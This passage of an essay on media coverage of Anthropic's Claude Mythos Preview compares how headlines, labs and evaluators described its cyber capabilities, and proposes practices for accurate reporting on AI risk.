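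| Comparison with other models | Test scores against Anthropic's next-best model | None | About 7 months ahead of trend, versus 3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| False alarms | No rate | None | Apparently fewer than earlier models |
| Spending | Up to $100 million in credits, but no cost per flaw | None | A possible cause of the surge in discoveries |
| Who measured | Anthropic and its partners | Not stated | Several research groups and companies |
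| Uncertainty | No margin of error | None | 3 to 13 months ahead (90% interval) |

A headline can't fit all of this, but any of the three could have included one checkable fact. The *Insurance Journal* headline also dropped a hedge from the article's first sentence, which says that fears "are looking overstated". The article also reports that experts had seen substantial improvements in finding flaws.

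Epoch AI's point about spending shows why a count of flaws can mislead. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase doesn't prove that the model was better, because companies were also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's credits, and an earlier model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

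### How details change in the retelling

Details changed as other writers repeated them. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) turned the announcement's "thousands" of serious flaws into "tens of thousands of bugs." Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* says the operating system itself is 27 years old. The same article says the model can get into "previously impenetrable" software.

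The UK government's AI Security Institute was more careful in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

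Writers described even this result in opposite ways. The institute reports "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks in its summary, while Quinn writes in an article that the model "struggles more" with complex, real-world attack chains. Both descriptions fit 3 successes in 10 attempts, because the institute compares the model with its predecessors and Quinn compares it with perfect performance. But "real-world" is wrong, because the test took place on a simulated network.

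Skeptics left out details too. Bruce Schneier and David Lie reasonably object in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic showed a "highlight reel" without the rate of false alarms. They add that the security company AISLE replicated many of the examples with smaller, cheaper models. But AISLE already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and gave the models only those pieces, as Nolan explains in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026). Recognizing a flaw in a preselected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase.

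In a later post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that journalists had "uncritically parroted" Anthropic. He said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence better supports Epoch AI's more cautious conclusion that the size of any advantage is unclear.

### A plain version

By early June 2026, a writer could have described the model like this:

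> Claude Mythos Preview is much better than earlier AI models at turning known software flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months ahead. It is less clear how much better the model is at finding new flaws, because companies also spent more on looking for them. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done this, but the network had no active defenders. Anthropic, which built the model, has limited access to about 50 organizations because it considers wider release dangerous. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious, and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

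A headline for this version could be "AI model gets better at exploiting software flaws, but gain in finding them is unclear". In April, before the review existed, a headline could have been "Anthropic withholds AI model it says is skilled at hacking", which states what happened and attributes the judgment of the model's skill to Anthropic.

The last two percentages come from Anthropic's own update, as reported in a press article reposted on longform.social. Both describe the same 1,752 reports, but "nine in ten of the flaws were real" makes the model sound reliable, while "nearly four in ten were not confirmed as serious" makes it sound careless.

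Nobody has tested whether the plain version leaves readers better informed than the announcement or the headlines. Researchers could randomly assign readers to one of the texts and ask them factual questions, such as how often the model completed the simulated attack and whether anyone was defending the network.

### Practices and the evidence for them

The table lists six practices, each with an example from the Mythos case. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other subjects or from studies that changed several things at once.

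| Practice | Example | Evidence that it helps readers |
|---|---|---|
| State the task and conditions | The network had no active defenders | Indirect. Drivers were less overconfident after a briefing that stressed a system's limits, but the name and tone also differed |
| Put failures beside successes | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | Indirect. Stating both outcomes removed the framing effect in the disease problem |
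| Give counts a comparison | 22 steps, versus 16 for the next best model | Untested for accuracy, though comparisons can move beliefs a lot |
| State the uncertainty | 3 to 13 months ahead of trend | Untested in the AI framing experiments |
| Say who measured it | A government institute, not the developer | Weak. Citing scientists instead of a news article barely changed beliefs about AI's energy use |
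| Give both readings of a result | First model to finish, but failed in 7 of 10 attempts | Indirect. Opposing messages tend to cancel out when people read them together |

Writers have to choose comparisons carefully, because mentioning only one result can make a model look revolutionary or ordinary. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier model found in a comparable scan. But the model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked software library. Reporting both results, and explaining that other AI tools had already searched curl, helps readers see where the model is most useful.

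The same applies to the number of flaws fixed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or about 6%. This could mean that many reports were unimportant or wrong, or that volunteers couldn't keep up. After five months, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings and even more that were withdrawn or duplicates, which led it to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings were real. The withdrawals and duplicates give some reason for doubt, but the small number of fixes gives little, because real flaws can go unrepaired for a long time.

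If 19 good studies support one conclusion and one weak study supports another, giving them equal space will leave readers less certain of the first than they should be. Writers should describe how strong the evidence is on each side, even if the result looks less balanced.

### What labs gain from hype and from alarm

AI companies compete for investors, staff and government contracts, and Axios (2026) lists public perception among the things Anthropic and OpenAI were fighting over. Praise helps a company sell a product, but alarm can help too, because a model that sounds too dangerous to release also sounds powerful. According to the Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal, the response to Anthropic's framing raised both the perceived threat and the company's stature.

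Others in the industry also benefit from alarm. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, the law and cybersecurity scholar Peter Swire points out that security vendors and companies' security chiefs have an incentive to stress severe consequences. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that organizations rarely suffer commercially for "predicting calamity".

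When a company has an incentive to issue a warning, the warning is weaker evidence, though it may still be true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would withhold a dangerous model 80% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. Learning that it has withheld the model should raise the estimated chance of danger to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%. If the company would withhold a harmless model 60% of the time to get publicity, the estimate should rise only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%.

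The New York Law Journal's *A Model Too Powerful to Release* treats the existence of such a model as enough reason to reject talk of "AI hype". The AI Security Institute's results are better evidence than the decision to withhold the model, because the institute wasn't selling it.

Labs can make their warnings more credible by giving outsiders early access and publishing totals as well as their best examples. Anthropic did some of this when it let the AI Security Institute test the model and acknowledged in its May update, *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Schneier and Lie want governments to require companies to publish overall performance figures. A lab could also announce before a test what it will measure and commit to publishing the result, whatever it shows. This would make it harder to show only the successes, though its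 effect on public judgment is untested.

### Abstracts, press releases and headlines

Researchers have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since striking results attract more attention than qualified ones. Silva Luna and colleagues' abstract and the University of Zurich's press release overstated the results they summarized.

In the abstract of a framing study, researchers should report the effect in points on the original scale, state whether the groups received the same facts, and mention the main outcomes that did not change. "The article raised trust by 0.1 points out of 7" is harder to exaggerate than "the article significantly increased trust". They should also check the press release against the paper, because many journalists will read only the release. These suggestions follow from the errors above, but nobody appears to have tested them on writing about AI.

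Journalists often don't write their own headlines, so a careful article can run under a misleading one. Newsrooms can check a headline by asking someone who has read only the headline what the system did, then comparing the answer with the article. News sites that already test which headline gets more clicks could also ask readers a factual question and choose the headline that produces fewer wrong answers.

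Journalists should disclose their own connections to a company they cover, so that readers can decide how much those connections matter. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* discloses near the top that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.

### When to replace human-like words

Some critics want writers to replace all language that makes AI sound human. One possible replacement is "probabilistic automation", a term in the title of a 2024 study led by Nanna Inie. Another is the FrameWorks Institute's definition of AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data.

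Experiments have found that such language has little effect on beliefs, so the case for replacing it depends mainly on accuracy. A writer can replace a word if it would lead readers to expect something wrong. "The program understands skin cancer" could become "the program sorts photographs of moles", which is also more informative. "Probabilistic automation" is less helpful, because most readers would need it explained and it applies to both mole programs and chatbots.

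Plainer definitions can create new misunderstandings. FrameWorks Institute warns that telling people AI isn't conscious may strengthen the idea that it is objective and free of error. The institute's message that humans are involved at every stage also has to be applied carefully to newer systems. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws "without any human steering". Saying that engineers used the model to find them would be true, but it would hide how little the engineers had to do. A writer could instead say that, after engineers gave it the task, the model searched the code and tested its own attacks. This describes both roles without implying that the model has feelings or a mind.

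### No description is neutral

Someone could object that this advice replaces one frame with another. Even the plain version puts exploiting before finding, and its writer decided that readers needed to know about the missing defenders. Entman's point that every text selects some aspects of reality applies to the plain version as much as to a headline.

Some selections of facts mislead people more than others. Two writers who disagree about regulation can still agree that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a reader who believes it succeeded every time is mistaken. A writer can therefore try to mislead fewer readers without claiming to be neutral. The writer can also ask someone with the opposite view which missing fact would most change a reader's mind, and then include it.

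Facts alone can't settle how much space an article should give to biased hiring compared with cyberattacks, because that depends partly on values. A writer can explain the choice, so that readers who disagree know what to look for elsewhere.

### A calm tone can understate a grave risk

If a danger is serious, a flat description may fail to make people act. Some independent observers took the Mythos announcement seriously. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed on the first day with limiting access, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. Rob Wiblin, who had made an explainer video about the model, later considered whether he and others had exaggerated its importance, and put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

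Epoch AI also concluded that the capabilities were more than hype. It expected that if such models became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. A writer who responded to the exaggerated headlines by calling the model "just another update" would also have misinformed readers, by understating its capabilities.

Writers can describe a serious risk calmly without being vague or reassuring. "Attackers could use this model to shut down a hospital's computers" is alarming because of its content, and if the evidence supports it, a writer should put it near the top. Adding "terrifying" would add no information. In experiments, tone alone changed general opinions of AI only slightly, and extreme wording made news articles seem less trustworthy, so writers have little to gain from exaggerating.

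Writers can also separate how likely a danger is from how urgently people should respond. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance of a cyberattack that would cost it $10 million, and can prevent the attack by spending $50,000 on software updates. The expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000, ten times the cost of the updates, so the hospital should install them at once even though the attack will probably never happen. Writers could convey this urgency without exaggerating the likelihood by writing, "An attack is unlikely, but it would be very expensive, so install the updates today."
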